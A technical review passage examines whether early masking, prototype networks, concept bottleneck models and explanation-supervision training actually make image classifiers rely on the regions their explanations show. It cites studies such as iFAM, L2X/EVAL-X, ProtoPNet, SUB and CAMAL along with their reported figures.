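The same study then builds early masking into a two-stage model. The first stage processes the whole image and divides it into parts, and the second processes each part separately and predicts the findings. The first stage is hard to train. With a soft mask, gradients can reach the first stage and adjust it, but some information crosses the boundary. With a hard mask, training can reveal that a selected patch is unhelpful but not that an excluded patch would have helped, so the selected parts may stay too small.

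Straight-through gradients combine the two. If $H_{\text{hard}}$ and $H_{\text{soft}}$ are the results with each kind of mask, the model computes

$$H = \mathrm{sg}(H_{\text{hard}}) + H_{\text{soft}} - \mathrm{sg}(H_{\text{soft}}) ,$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$ tells the training procedure to treat a value as a constant. The last two terms cancel, so the output is exactly that of the hard mask. The gradient is that of the soft mask, because the other terms count as constants.

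| Model | Overlap with the correct region (X-rays) |
|---|---|
| One stage, late masking | 0.58 |
| Two stages, hard masks | 0.56 |
| Two stages, hard masks with straight-through gradients | 0.76 |
| Two stages, soft masks | 0.28 |

The straight-through model's 0.76 partly reflects the size of its masks, which are the largest of any version. The measure counts any overlap, however small, so a mask over the entire image would score 1. The other versions often covered only the left lung, while this one covered both, which explains some of the gain without any change in the evidence the model uses.

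The study attributes the soft-mask result on the X-rays to leakage, but the single-stage model leaks more and scored twice as high. On faces, soft masks gave the same part specificity as straight-through gradients (both 0.167, compared with 0.017 for the single-stage model). So something else may have gone wrong in training on the X-rays.

Strict isolation roughly doubles the computation, from 17.2 to 37.8 billion operations per image, and can reduce accuracy. The AUC on X-rays fell from 0.876 with one stage to 0.810 with the isolated second stage alone. Adding the scores of both stages raised it to 0.884, which the study presents as achieving both accuracy and faithfulness. However, the first stage's score depends on the whole image, so the combined score is no longer guaranteed to depend only on the selected regions.

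### iFAM

*Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) presents iFAM, a model that classifies objects in two stages. First, a vision transformer called the selector receives the whole image and assigns each patch to one of $K$ parts or to the background. iFAM then merges the parts into one binary mask, and a second vision transformer, the predictor, receives only the patches inside it. Straight-through gradients let the predictor's errors train the selector. Training requires class labels but no object outlines.

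Context helps a model find an object but can mislead it about what the object is. Splitting the work between a selector and a predictor addresses this problem. The selector can use the surroundings to find a half-hidden bird, while the predictor has to name the species from the selected patches.

iFAM reached 84.3% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 84.6% for DINOv2, the backbone it starts from. Its background gap on the Backgrounds Challenge was 2.4 points, compared with 6.0 for DINOv2. Nearly all the improvement came from objects on random backgrounds, where accuracy rose from 87.1% to 91.1%. The researchers estimate that the second pass increases computation by 30% if the selection covers 30% of the image.

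In the Waterbirds test, 95% of the training photographs show waterbirds on water or landbirds on land. On the hardest combination of bird and background, iFAM reached 97.0% accuracy, but the better of two DINOv2 versions without masks already reached 95.8%. The effect of early masking is clearer in the harder version with 200 species, where iFAM scored 86.1% with four parts and removing the second stage reduced this to 76.0%. Replacing the hard masks with soft ones lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. Applying the mask early therefore improved accuracy much more than making it binary, although only a binary mask supports the guarantee.

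The parts have the same meaning across images, so a user can remove one from every image. This was tested on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs in which the training cats are mostly indoors and the dogs outdoors. In a model with eight parts, one consistently captured indoor furnishings. Removing it raised accuracy on the harder group from 78.8% to 81.7%, and also removing patches that fitted their assigned part poorly raised it to 83.0%. The same two steps raised the single-stage model's accuracy by only 1.3 points, as one would expect if its remaining features still contained information about the furniture.

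The user still has to recognise which part is spurious. Aniraj and colleagues suggest automating this step by removing each part in turn and checking accuracy on validation images, which works only if those images include cases where the shortcut fails. Choosing fewer parts helped more than the repair did, as iFAM with four parts scored 88.6% without any intervention.

Masking can leave much of a shortcut problem unsolved, as the results for collapsed lungs show. On an X-ray collection where models can use chest drains as a shortcut, iFAM's AUC was 0.921 on average but 0.659 for the hardest group of patients, for whom the single-stage model scored 0.481. A chest drain lies inside the body, close to the region a doctor would examine, so it can easily end up inside the selection. Removing the part of the selection that covered the central chest, where drains often appear, raised the hardest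 group's AUC to 0.673 and lowered the average to 0.906.

### Passing the answer through the mask

A selector that receives the whole image can also recognise the object and convey its class through the choice of region. Suppose it selects the top-left corner of every cat picture and the top-right corner of every dog picture, and both corners show plain wall. The predictor can learn that "left" means cat and "right" means dog, and the model will classify every picture correctly. The guarantee still holds, because the predictor received only a piece of wall, but the mask doesn't show why the model answered "cat".

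In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed that this happens in practice. They trained L2X, an existing method that trains a selector and a predictor together, on handwritten digits and let it select only one pixel per image. It classified 96.0% of the digits correctly. The selected pixel's position can identify the digit even though its brightness can't. The images have 784 pixels, so the position can carry up to $\log_2 784 \approx 9.6$ bits, and identifying one of ten digits takes only $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits.

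They also proved that such a code can be the best solution to the training problem. If the image determines the label, there are at least as many pixels as classes, and training penalises larger selections, the optimal selector picks at most one pixel per image. Real evidence usually takes more pixels than a code, so a penalty meant to keep explanations short can favour the code.

In a related failure, the selector omits the evidence that determines where to look. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. Heart imaging best predicts the patient's risk when troponin is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be more useful when it is normal. A selector can use the troponin value to choose the right scan, then leave troponin out of the selection. The predictor can still infer whether troponin was abnormal from which scan it receives. In their simulations,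 three methods that train the selector and predictor together included the deciding feature in only 24% to 62% of cases, although it mattered in every case.

### Proposed remedies

To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues train a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on randomly masked images:

$$\max_q \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\, \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\log q(y \mid x \text{ masked by } r)\big] ,$$

where $q$ is the evaluator's probability for the correct label and $r$ keeps each pixel with probability ½, whatever the image shows. The left corner is then visible equally often for cats and dogs, so its visibility can't become a code. Retraining on the selector's own masks, as ROAR does, would let the new network learn the code.

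With EVAL-X as the evaluator, L2X's accuracy on digits fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, about the level of guessing. On X-rays with and without an enlarged heart, it fell from 75.0% to 54.0%, where guessing gives about 50%. Part of a drop could come from unfamiliar input, because an evaluator trained with half the pixels visible may handle a single pixel badly. To check this, the researchers compared EVAL-X with separate models trained for each set of features and found similar results.

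REAL-X, the proposed remedy, trains the predictor on random masks and trains only the selector to choose informative regions. On digits, its accuracy was 93.8%, or 86.7% when measured with EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked four methods' selections on 50 heart X-rays by whether they showed enough to make the diagnosis, and REAL-X's average rank was 1.08. That ranking measures plausibility, but the EVAL-X result on digits is evidence that the selected pixels themselves carry the information.

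*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025), which concerns text models, adds an attacker. The attacker selects pieces of the input that make the predictor output a randomly chosen wrong class, and training pushes the predictor to give every class equal probability when it sees those pieces. In the corner example, the attacker would select the left corner of dog pictures. The predictor would learn that the left corner is not evidence of a cat, so the corner would no longer work as a code for the class.

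A subtler selector can choose real evidence for an answer it has already reached. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows this with film reviews. After a model predicts a review's label, the method selects words by how strongly they are associated with that label, so the words support the label but did not lead to the prediction. With ten words per review, EVAL-X reached 83.7% accuracy and did not flag the selections as a code for the prediction.

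An X-ray selector could do the same. It might detect a chest drain, then select the piece of lung edge that looks most like a collapse. A predictor trained on random masks would then predict a collapse, because the piece looks like one. The user would see a plausible region that the predictor does rely on, but would not see that the selector chose it because of the drain.

iFAM takes another approach and restricts the shapes that the selector can produce. Its training favours smooth parts that recur across images and move with the object, which makes arbitrary codes harder to form. Without these requirements and with a single part, accuracy fell from 86.1% to 80.2% on the 200-species test and from 88.6% to 79.1% on MetaShift's harder group. The comparison changes the number of parts as well as the requirements, and it measures robustness to backgrounds rather than the information carried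 by the mask.

### What the mask proves

A two-stage model computes

$$y = p(x_S, S), \qquad S = \sigma(x) ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the selector, $S$ the selected region, $x_S$ its content and $p$ the predictor. Early masking guarantees that content outside $S$ can't affect $p$ as long as $S$ stays the same. But changing that content can change $S$, and through it the output. The corner selector shows the difference, starting from a picture of a cat.

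| Change to the picture | Region given to the predictor | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | Left corner | Cat |
| Repaint the left corner | Left corner | Cat |
| Replace the cat with a dog, keep the old mask | Left corner | Cat |
| Replace the cat with a dog, run the selector again | Right corner | Dog |

The model as a whole relies on the animal, which is outside the mask, and not on the content of the region it highlights. The test with the old mask can't reveal this, because it checks only what the architecture already guarantees. Finding out what the whole model relies on requires changing the image and running both stages again.

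The background experiments on iFAM do this, since the selector processes each new picture from the start. iFAM's small background gap is therefore good evidence that little information about the background reaches the answer by either route. The gap doesn't show how the selector uses the object itself. A selector could recognise a species from the bill and then outline the bird in a way that reveals the species, and changing the background would not expose this. It also would not expose a selector that uses a chest drain to decide which piece of lung to show. To test for that, a researcher would have to paint out the drain and check both whether the mask moves and whether the diagnosis changes.

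## Do part prototypes and named concepts refer to the regions they seem to?

A mask or heat map can show where a model may have found its evidence, but not what the evidence was. Prototype networks and concept bottleneck models are meant to show both. Prototype networks display similar pieces of training photographs, while concept bottleneck models list named properties, such as "black bill". Both kinds of model score these prototypes or concepts and use the scores to produce the answer. But as *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* points out, they usually compute the scores from features in which a deep backbone has already mixed information from across the image. The displayed picture or name can therefore differ from the evidence behind its score.

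### ProtoPNet

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the best-known prototype network, ProtoPNet, and trained it to recognise 200 species of birds. It classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. A convolutional backbone turns the image into a 7 by 7 grid of feature vectors.
2. The network compares each of these 49 vectors with 2,000 learned vectors called prototypes, ten for each species.
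3. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest similarity found anywhere on the grid.
4. A linear layer multiplies the 2,000 similarities by its weights and adds them up to give a score for each species.

The similarity to a prototype $p$ is

$$s_p = \max_z \, \log \frac{\lVert z - p \rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z - p \rVert^2 + \epsilon} ,$$

where $z$ runs over the grid's vectors and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, two identical vectors have a similarity of 9.2. The similarity falls to 4.6 at a squared distance of 0.01 and to 0.7 at a squared distance of 1.

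Training first pulls the features of each species towards its own prototypes and away from those of other species. It then replaces every prototype with the nearest feature vector from a training photograph of the same species, so that the network can display a real picture for each one. Finally, it retrains the linear layer and pushes the weights between prototypes and other species towards zero, so that the score for a species depends mainly on how closely the bird resembles that species' own prototypes.

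For one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, ProtoPNet computed a similarity of 6.499 to a prototype taken from a woodpecker's head and 4.392 to one taken from a wing. The display draws a box around each matching region and puts the training patch next to it to show that "this looks like that". Depending on the backbone, ProtoPNet's accuracy on cropped photographs ranged from 3.5 percentage points below an ordinary network's to 2.9 points above it.

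*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of part-prototype models, lists three reasons researchers consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: the final layer is linear, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The architecture guarantees the first two, but the third depends on whether a prototype's vector describes the image patch in its box.

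### What the box assumes

ProtoPNet draws a box by enlarging the 7 by 7 similarity map to the size of the image and finding the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of pixels. It does this for both the training photograph and the new one. The procedure assumes that the vector at each grid position describes the image at that position.

VGG-16, one of the backbones Chen and colleagues used, has thirteen layers of 3 by 3 filters and five layers that halve the grid. By the earlier formula, a feature in its last grid has a receptive field 212 pixels wide. In a 224-pixel image, that can cover about 90% of the picture, whereas one grid cell corresponds to a square only 32 pixels wide. The effective receptive field is usually smaller, so the box may be roughly right, but VGG-16's architecture doesn't ensure this, as a BagNet's does. The boxed head of one bird may match the boxed head of another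 partly because the two birds have similar wings.

### Similar to the network or to a person

The display also assumes that patches the network scores as similar look similar to the viewer, and vice versa. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested both assumptions in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*

The researchers first looked for patches that the network treats as similar but a person would not. They took a photograph in which a head prototype matched the bird's head and changed pixel values by at most 8 on a scale of 255 until the prototype matched another place better, such as the belly. A person could not notice the change, and the network still named the right species. They counted a photograph as a success if they could move the match for at least one of its five best-matching prototypes, and they succeeded for 99.5% of 200 photographs with a ResNet-18 backbone and 93.0% with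 a ResNet-34. Training on deliberately altered images reduced these figures to 34.0% and 27.0%, but accuracy also fell, from 75.8% to 56.3% with the ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% with the ResNet-34.

Such alterations don't occur by chance, but the experiment shows that the similarity score can depend on patterns people can't see. It doesn't show that the features at the belly carried information from the head, because the researchers changed pixels at the belly too.

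Their second experiment is more realistic. They applied strong JPEG compression to the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen species, as might happen if the pictures came from two sources. The trained networks found sensible matches in compressed test photographs, but the similarities dropped sharply on the uncompressed originals, which look almost the same to a person. With a ResNet-18, accuracy fell from 80.2% on test images compressed the same way as the training images to 44.8% on the originals.

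The network had learned to use compression as a shortcut, but its display still showed one bird's head next to another's. The box may even have marked the right region, since compression leaves traces throughout the image. But the viewer can't tell which property of the patch mattered, as with the BagNet patches of fingers and fish. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) therefore adds a separate explanation of the learned prototypes.

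Compressing a random half of the training images, regardless of species, largely removed the shortcut. Accuracy on the original images was then 76.3%, about the same as for a ResNet-18 version trained on ordinary photographs. Compression still changed the similarities somewhat. The fix was easy, but it required knowing what the shortcut was.

### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, make the model name its evidence. One network predicts a list of concepts that people have chosen, and a second, usually much smaller, predicts the label from those concepts alone:

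$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}) .$$

For bird photographs, the concepts were 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. For knee X-rays, they were ten signs of arthritis, such as bone spurs, and the model graded the disease from 0 to 3. Training requires labels for all the concepts. Developers can train the two networks separately or jointly. In joint training, a setting $\lambda$ determines how much weight correct concepts get compared with correct final answers.

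On birds, the joint model misclassified 19.9% of photographs and the separately trained one 24.0%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. The bottleneck models predicted the bird attributes with an error of about 3%. On knees, they were about as accurate as the ordinary model.

A user who disagrees with a predicted concept can change it, and the second network then computes a new answer. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predictions with the recorded labels. Correcting two concepts per knee reduced the typical error in the grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. Bird classification also improved, but a large gain took several corrections.

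The low concept error on birds doesn't establish that the network uses the named parts. The original attribute labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same labels by majority vote. If most crows were labelled as having black wings, every crow got that label. A network could therefore predict every attribute correctly by recognising the species and outputting that species' labels, without using the wing to determine wing colour.

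### A black bill inferred from the legs

Suppose adults of species A have black bills and black legs, while species B has yellow bills and yellow legs. The training photographs show only adults, and the only concept is "black bill". Leg colour predicts this concept perfectly, so the first network may learn to use the legs. The second network outputs A if the concept is 1 and B if it is 0. A young bird of species A has black legs but still has a yellow bill.

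| Photograph | "Black bill" | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Adult A | 1 | A |
| Adult A, bill repainted yellow | 1 | A |
| Adult A, legs repainted yellow | 0 | B |
| Young A | 1 | A |
| Young A, after the user corrects the concept | 0 | B |

The explanation "A, because the bill is black" describes the second network accurately, but the model as a whole relies on the legs. When the user sees that the young bird's bill is yellow and corrects the model, the right answer becomes a wrong one. The correction replaces reliable information about the legs with a bill colour that is misleading for young birds.

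The bird simulation by Koh and colleagues couldn't reveal this problem because it took its corrections from each species' list of attributes, so the "true" value for the young bird would still have been "black bill". They acknowledge that assuming identical attributes within a species makes their results optimistic. The gains on knee X-rays are more convincing because each X-ray had its own labels. Even on knees, correcting the concepts slightly increased the error of one joint model, which they had trained with too little weight on the concepts.

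Concept leakage is a separate problem, in which a concept's value carries information about the label that its name doesn't convey. Suppose a network that uses only the bill gives crows 0.98 for "black bill" and ravens 0.91, because their bills differ in shape. A user reads both values as "yes", but the second network can separate the species with a threshold at 0.95. Rounding the values to 0 or 1 would prevent this leakage, but it would not help with the legs in the table, where the values are already 0 and 1.

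### Hiding the part that a concept names

A concept prediction respects locality if it depends only on the region that the concept is about. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested this by blacking out either the part a concept refers to or an unrelated part, and measuring the average change in the concept's predicted probability. If a model respects locality, the probability should change a lot when the relevant part is hidden and hardly at all when an unrelated part is.

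They used pictures of triangles and squares, the bird photographs, and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes where the concepts are objects such as bowls. Besides standard bottleneck models, they tested concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector, and probabilistic ones, which also represent uncertainty. Label-free models get their concepts from a language model instead of human annotations. Each table cell gives the change after hiding the relevant region, followed by the change after hiding an unrelated one.

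| Model | Shapes | Birds | Everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.500 / 0.052 | 0.113 / 0.107 | 0.144 / 0.095 |
| Concept embedding | 0.380 / 0.355 | 0.035 / 0.034 | 0.024 / 0.020 |
| Probabilistic | 0.384 / 0.329 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.024 / 0.008 |
| Label-free | not tested | 0.053 / 0.052 | not tested |

On birds, hiding the part an attribute describes had hardly more effect on the prediction than hiding a different part. In one photograph, the predicted tail colour stayed the same after the tail was hidden. The small effects are partly expected, because most of the 112 attributes are absent from any given bird, and a prediction of "no" for "red bill" should stay at "no" when the bill is hidden. The similarity of the two effects is therefore more informative than their size.

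Raman and colleagues suggest that the newer designs may reduce the problem. The bird results don't support this, because hiding the right part also affected these models less. On shapes, their predictions were much less local than the standard model's.

However, the standard model's good result on shapes depends on how the image is changed. In another test, the researchers kept the concept's own region fixed and searched for the pattern elsewhere that changed the prediction most. For the same seven-layer network, the average change was 1.000, the largest possible, even though the shapes at different positions were independent and so gave the network no shortcut to learn. The patterns found by this search are unlike anything in the training data, so the test shows that outside information can affect a concept, while hiding a region comes closer to measuring how much it ordinarily does.

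In *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) found that a standard model assigned a probability of 86.4% to "grey forehead" for one bird, and still assigned 82.7% after they removed the bird's head. To test this more widely, they computed a heat map for each concept, drew a box 90 pixels wide around its peak and checked whether the annotated body part fell inside. For the standard model, it did so in only 11.7% to 26.2% of cases, depending on the backbone.

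Some of the low scores may be due to the maps, which came from a variant of Grad-CAM. Removing the head gives better evidence because it involves no map.

### Birds with one part changed

Testing whether a model infers a concept from the rest of the bird requires birds with unusual combinations of attributes. In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) generated 38,400 images of such birds, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. The dataset has 50 images for each of 768 pairings, drawn from 33 species and 32 substituted attributes.

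Image generators tend to draw an ordinary blue jay despite such requests. The researchers therefore generated two images together from the same random noise, one of the blue jay and one of a bird that the generator could easily draw with a yellow crown. At each step, they averaged the generator's predictions for the two images wherever they were similar, then gradually let the images diverge. A vision-language model filtered the results, and people checked a sample for each attribute.

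They then tested bottleneck models trained on real bird photographs using other researchers' methods. The table covers the 17 substituted attributes that these models learned.

| | Detects the new attribute | Rejects the replaced one | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| Standard, trained separately | 40.8% | 51.6% | 95.9% |
| Standard, trained jointly | 34.3% | 54.0% | 96.1% |
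| One network per concept | 0.4% | 100.0% | 78.3% |
| Concept embedding | 45.7% | 87.2% | 77.9% |
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

People score lower on the real photographs because the correct answers there are species-level labels, which often don't match the individual bird. The standard models do very well against those labels, but when one of a bird's attributes is replaced, they miss the new attribute most of the time and predict the old one in almost half the images. For a blue jay with a yellow crown, one model predicted exactly the list of concepts for an ordinary blue jay.

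Bader and colleagues stress that every model detected the new attribute less often than random guessing would. That comparison is unfair to some of them, because a model that rarely answers "yes" will miss many attributes but also make few false claims. The average of the first two columns is clearly above chance for the concept embedding model (66%) but not for the separately trained standard model (46%). The network trained for each concept almost always answered "no".

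Generated images might also confuse models trained on photographs. The researchers limited this risk by choosing species that an existing bird classifier recognised in every one of 20 generated test images. The results are therefore good evidence that the standard models don't determine these attributes from the parts named in them, but they don't show whether the models use the species as a whole or some other part, such as the legs.

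Large-scale training helped only partly. CLIP-style models had to choose one attribute from a group, such as the possible crown colours, or "none". The best model chose the new attribute in 46.8% of images, compared with 9.3% for guessing and 92.4% for people. Depending on the model, they chose the replaced attribute in 18% to 27% of images, at least twice as often as by chance.

### Repairs and the value of correction

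One response to these findings is to tie concepts to specific locations in the image. Huang and colleagues suspect that standard models go wrong because they average features over the whole image before predicting concepts. Their model instead predicts each concept from 2,000 ProtoPNet-style prototypes, which are matched to individual grid positions. With a ResNet-18, this raised the share of concepts for which the box contained the right part from 22.6% to 44.6%.

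They then added training penalties to keep the grid aligned with the image. One requires positions that are similar in an early layer to be similar in the last layer too. A second requires the feature grid to flip or rotate when the image does. This is not enough alone, because a network could satisfy it by storing the same summary of the whole image at every position. A third makes concepts about the same body part use the same place and concepts about different parts use different ones. Together, the penalties raised the share to 62.8%, with slightly higher classification accuracy than the standard model. Across eight backbones, the full method scored an average of 40.2 points higher than the standard model.

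Part of this gain may come from better maps, since the third penalty acts directly on the maps being tested, while the standard model had to rely on Grad-CAM-style maps. Huang and colleagues therefore also blacked out the relevant body parts, and their full model's concept accuracy fell significantly, as expected if the concepts depend on those parts. A two-stage model with early masking would give a stricter guarantee.

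Hard concept bottleneck models prevent leakage through the exact values of concepts by passing on only yes-or-no decisions, but in tests by Huang and colleagues this did little to help them place concepts in the right part of the image. They placed concepts correctly somewhat more often than standard models with six of the eight backbones and less often with the other two, but never in more than 28.1% of cases.

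Concepts can also be useful when the model infers them from the wrong place. Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds so that each species had its own type of background in training and a different one in the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test images, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models. Each concept occurs in several species and therefore appears on several backgrounds, so the background is a poor cue for it.

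Correcting a concept helps when its true value is better evidence than what the model used. In the bird example it was worse, because young birds have misleading bills. Suppose an X-ray model infers "visible edge of a collapsed lung" from a chest drain. If the patient's lung has healed, a radiologist would find no such edge and set the concept to 0, and the model would correctly change its answer to "no collapse". This works because the radiologist's own reading of the image replaces the faulty concept prediction, so it requires the radiologist to check the concept on every image, including those where the model's answer and explanation look right.

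## Can training make a model rely on regions that people mark?

A radiologist who has to check a concept on every X-ray saves little time by using the model. The radiologist could instead mark the parts of the training images that should or shouldn't matter, and developers could train the model to use or ignore those parts accordingly. Researchers call this explanation supervision. Unlike early masking, it leaves the whole image available to the model, so it can discourage reliance on a region but can't rule it out.

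### A penalty on gradients

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, apply the idea to gradients. For each training image $n$, an annotator supplies a mask with $A_{nd}=1$ for every pixel $d$ that should be irrelevant and 0 for the rest. Training then minimises

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk} \log \hat{y}_{nk} + \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d} \Big( A_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk} \Big)^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2 .$$

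The first term is the usual classification error, where $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the model's probability for class $k$ and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The second term is large if tiny changes to the marked pixels would change the logarithms of these probabilities. The third term keeps the network's parameters $\theta_i$ small. Ross and colleagues chose not to also require large gradients on relevant pixels, because these gradients should often be small when the model is far from changing its answer, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

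They tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network trained without the penalty classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. When the squares were marked as irrelevant and the penalty was applied, test accuracy was about 96%, matching the same design's accuracy on ordinary digits.

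The number of masks needed depends on how training uses them. In an artificial task that two different rules could solve, networks always learned the same rule. Switching them to the other rule took about 1,000 annotated images (5% of the data), but only 50 if every training batch included some of them.

Choosing the strength $\lambda_1$ is harder, because using the shortcut improves a model's score on a validation set that also contains it. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about equally large.

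### From pixel masks to rough boxes

Later methods replace the gradient with other attribution maps. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, compared several maps and penalties on everyday photographs, using boxes around objects instead of exact outlines. Their own penalty, the Energy loss, is minus the share of positive attribution that falls inside the box. It doesn't specify where in the box the attribution should be, whereas an older penalty, the $L_1$ loss, pushes the map towards uniform attribution throughout the box, including any road or sky in it.

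This difference matters when the boxes are rough. Enlarging them by up to 50% hardly affected models trained with the Energy loss but made the results of the $L_1$ loss markedly worse. Boxes on only 1% of the PASCAL VOC training images (25 images) were enough to raise the share of attribution inside the boxes by up to 23 percentage points for a B-cos network, and its classification score fell by only 0.3 points.

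These figures show that the maps became more plausible, not that the models' reliance changed.

### The map can change while reliance stays the same

Training can reduce a penalty on a map without changing what the model relies on. Suppose an X-ray model's score for "collapsed lung" depends only on the brightness $x$ of the place where a drain would be. The score is −2 up to $x=0.5$, rises steadily to 2 at $x=1.5$, and stays there. In the training images, $x$ is either 0 (no drain) or 2 (drain). The slope is 0 at both values, so the gradient penalty is 0. But removing the drain lowers the predicted probability of a collapsed lung from 88% to 12%.

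Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, deliberately manipulated maps by continuing to train three standard convolutional networks with a penalty on the map. This radically changed the maps produced by gradients, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation without hurting accuracy. A large change in a map therefore needn't affect performance, but equal accuracy doesn't prove that the networks still relied on the same regions.

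The same thing can happen when the aim is to improve a model. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained text classifiers to tell positive reviews from negative ones and to concentrate their last-layer attention on words that people had marked as reasons. The attention's AUC for separating marked from unmarked words rose from 0.36 to 0.79, but the AUC for another attribution method, which follows contributions through the whole network, stayed at about 0.58. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the classifiers satisfied the penalty in the last layer while still using other words in earlier layers. Average performance on reviews from new sources still improved slightly, so such an improvement isn't evidence that the model relies on the marked words.

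A penalty on attention rollout, which covers all layers, was harder to satisfy in this way. When the researchers forced this penalty low, other attribution methods also shifted towards the marked words, but the classification score on the original test set fell from 94.4 to 91.1. This evidence is limited because it only compares maps with other maps. Heo and colleagues report that a manipulation aimed at one mapping method can transfer to others, so finding out what the model relies on requires changing the input, not just checking that methods agree.

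### What happens when the shortcut changes

Ross and colleagues' digit test is such an intervention, since the random squares break the link between shade and digit. The result shows that the penalty can change reliance, not only gradients. The squares came in ten shades, so to keep using them with zero gradients, a network would have needed to learn a separate flat step for each shade, which is probably harder than learning the digits.

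Rao and colleagues used a stricter version of the Waterbirds test, in which the background matched the bird in every training photograph. They supplied boxes for 1% of the images. With the Energy loss, accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land rose from 43.4% to 56.1%. With two classes, 56.1% is close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the background must still have had a strong influence. In a reversed version, the model classified the background, and the annotations marked the area outside the box. Accuracy on the hardest group rose from 56.6% to 62.8%, so the method can also push a model towards using the background when people want it to.

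In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) make the most direct comparison. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, or a tint over the whole image. They then compared two ways of using the same outlines of the clothing. One penalised the attribution map, either for highlighting anything outside the outline or for failing to match it. The other changed the training images, for example by adding copies that showed only the clothing.

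Penalising the map increased the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average but improved average accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Changing the training images improved average accuracy by up to 4.8 points. These figures somewhat overstate the gains from both approaches, because the researchers chose each method's strength by its accuracy on images with random shortcuts, and a developer unaware of the shortcut wouldn't have such images.

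To check reliance separately, they showed the trained models either the clothing or the shortcut alone and computed

$$\Phi = \text{accuracy}_{\text{clothing only}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{shortcut only}} .$$

The gains from changing the images came with greater reliance on the clothing. The clearest gains came from the clothing-only copies when the shortcut was a corner square or a strongly correlated background. These copies helped much less with the tint, which also covers the clothing and so remains after masking. Even where they work, they mainly teach a model that the clothing is sufficient, and don't directly discourage it from using a shortcut when both are present. The variant that directly discouraged shortcut use, by discouraging confident answers when the clothing was missing, was the least reliable.

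### CAMAL

Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, train networks to match exact object outlines. They call the map they supervise "attention", but in their experiments it is a Grad-CAM map, scaled from 0 to 1, and not a transformer's attention weights. If $\alpha$ is the map's average value inside the outline and $\beta$ its average outside, the training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda (\beta - \alpha) ,$$

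averaged over the images in a batch. A map with an average of 0.6 on a dog and 0.2 elsewhere contributes −0.4. Including $\alpha$ means that a map restricted to the dog's nose scores worse than one that covers the whole dog, whereas a penalty only on the outside would treat them alike.

The researchers trained six networks on each of three image collections: breast ultrasound scans, 37 breeds of cats and dogs, and 102 kinds of flowers. They measured alignment by intersection over union, which is the area that the map and the outline share divided by the total area they cover together. The table gives results for two of the networks.

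| Network and images | Overlap, ordinary training | Overlap, CAMAL | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, CAMAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ultrasound | 14.4% | 33.9% | 80.1% | 84.1% |
| Vision transformer, ultrasound | 4.2% | 44.0% | 70.3% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-18, pets | 10.8% | 67.2% | 73.9% | 78.2% |
| Vision transformer, pets | 7.9% | 79.9% | 86.6% | 84.0% |
| ResNet-18, flowers | 9.6% | 70.0% | 90.1% | 92.4% |
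| Vision transformer, flowers | 5.6% | 80.8% | 88.6% | 93.8% |

Faithfulness improved much less than alignment. Across all networks and collections, the area under the deletion curve was 13.6% lower than with ordinary training, and the area under the insertion curve was 6.4% higher. The "over 35%" improvement that Hundal and colleagues emphasise is relative to networks guided by rough maps from CLIP, not to ordinary training. Part of the gain over ordinary training may come from smoother maps or from differences in how the networks react to blacked-out pixels.

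The higher accuracy may not come from better use of the object. The CLIP-guided networks' maps overlapped the outlines by only about 2% to 13%, yet these networks were about as accurate as those trained with CAMAL, which was ahead in just half of the 18 comparisons. The accuracy tests also used held-out images from the same collections, so a background shortcut would have kept working. Showing that CAMAL changes what a network relies on would require a test like the one with random backgrounds.

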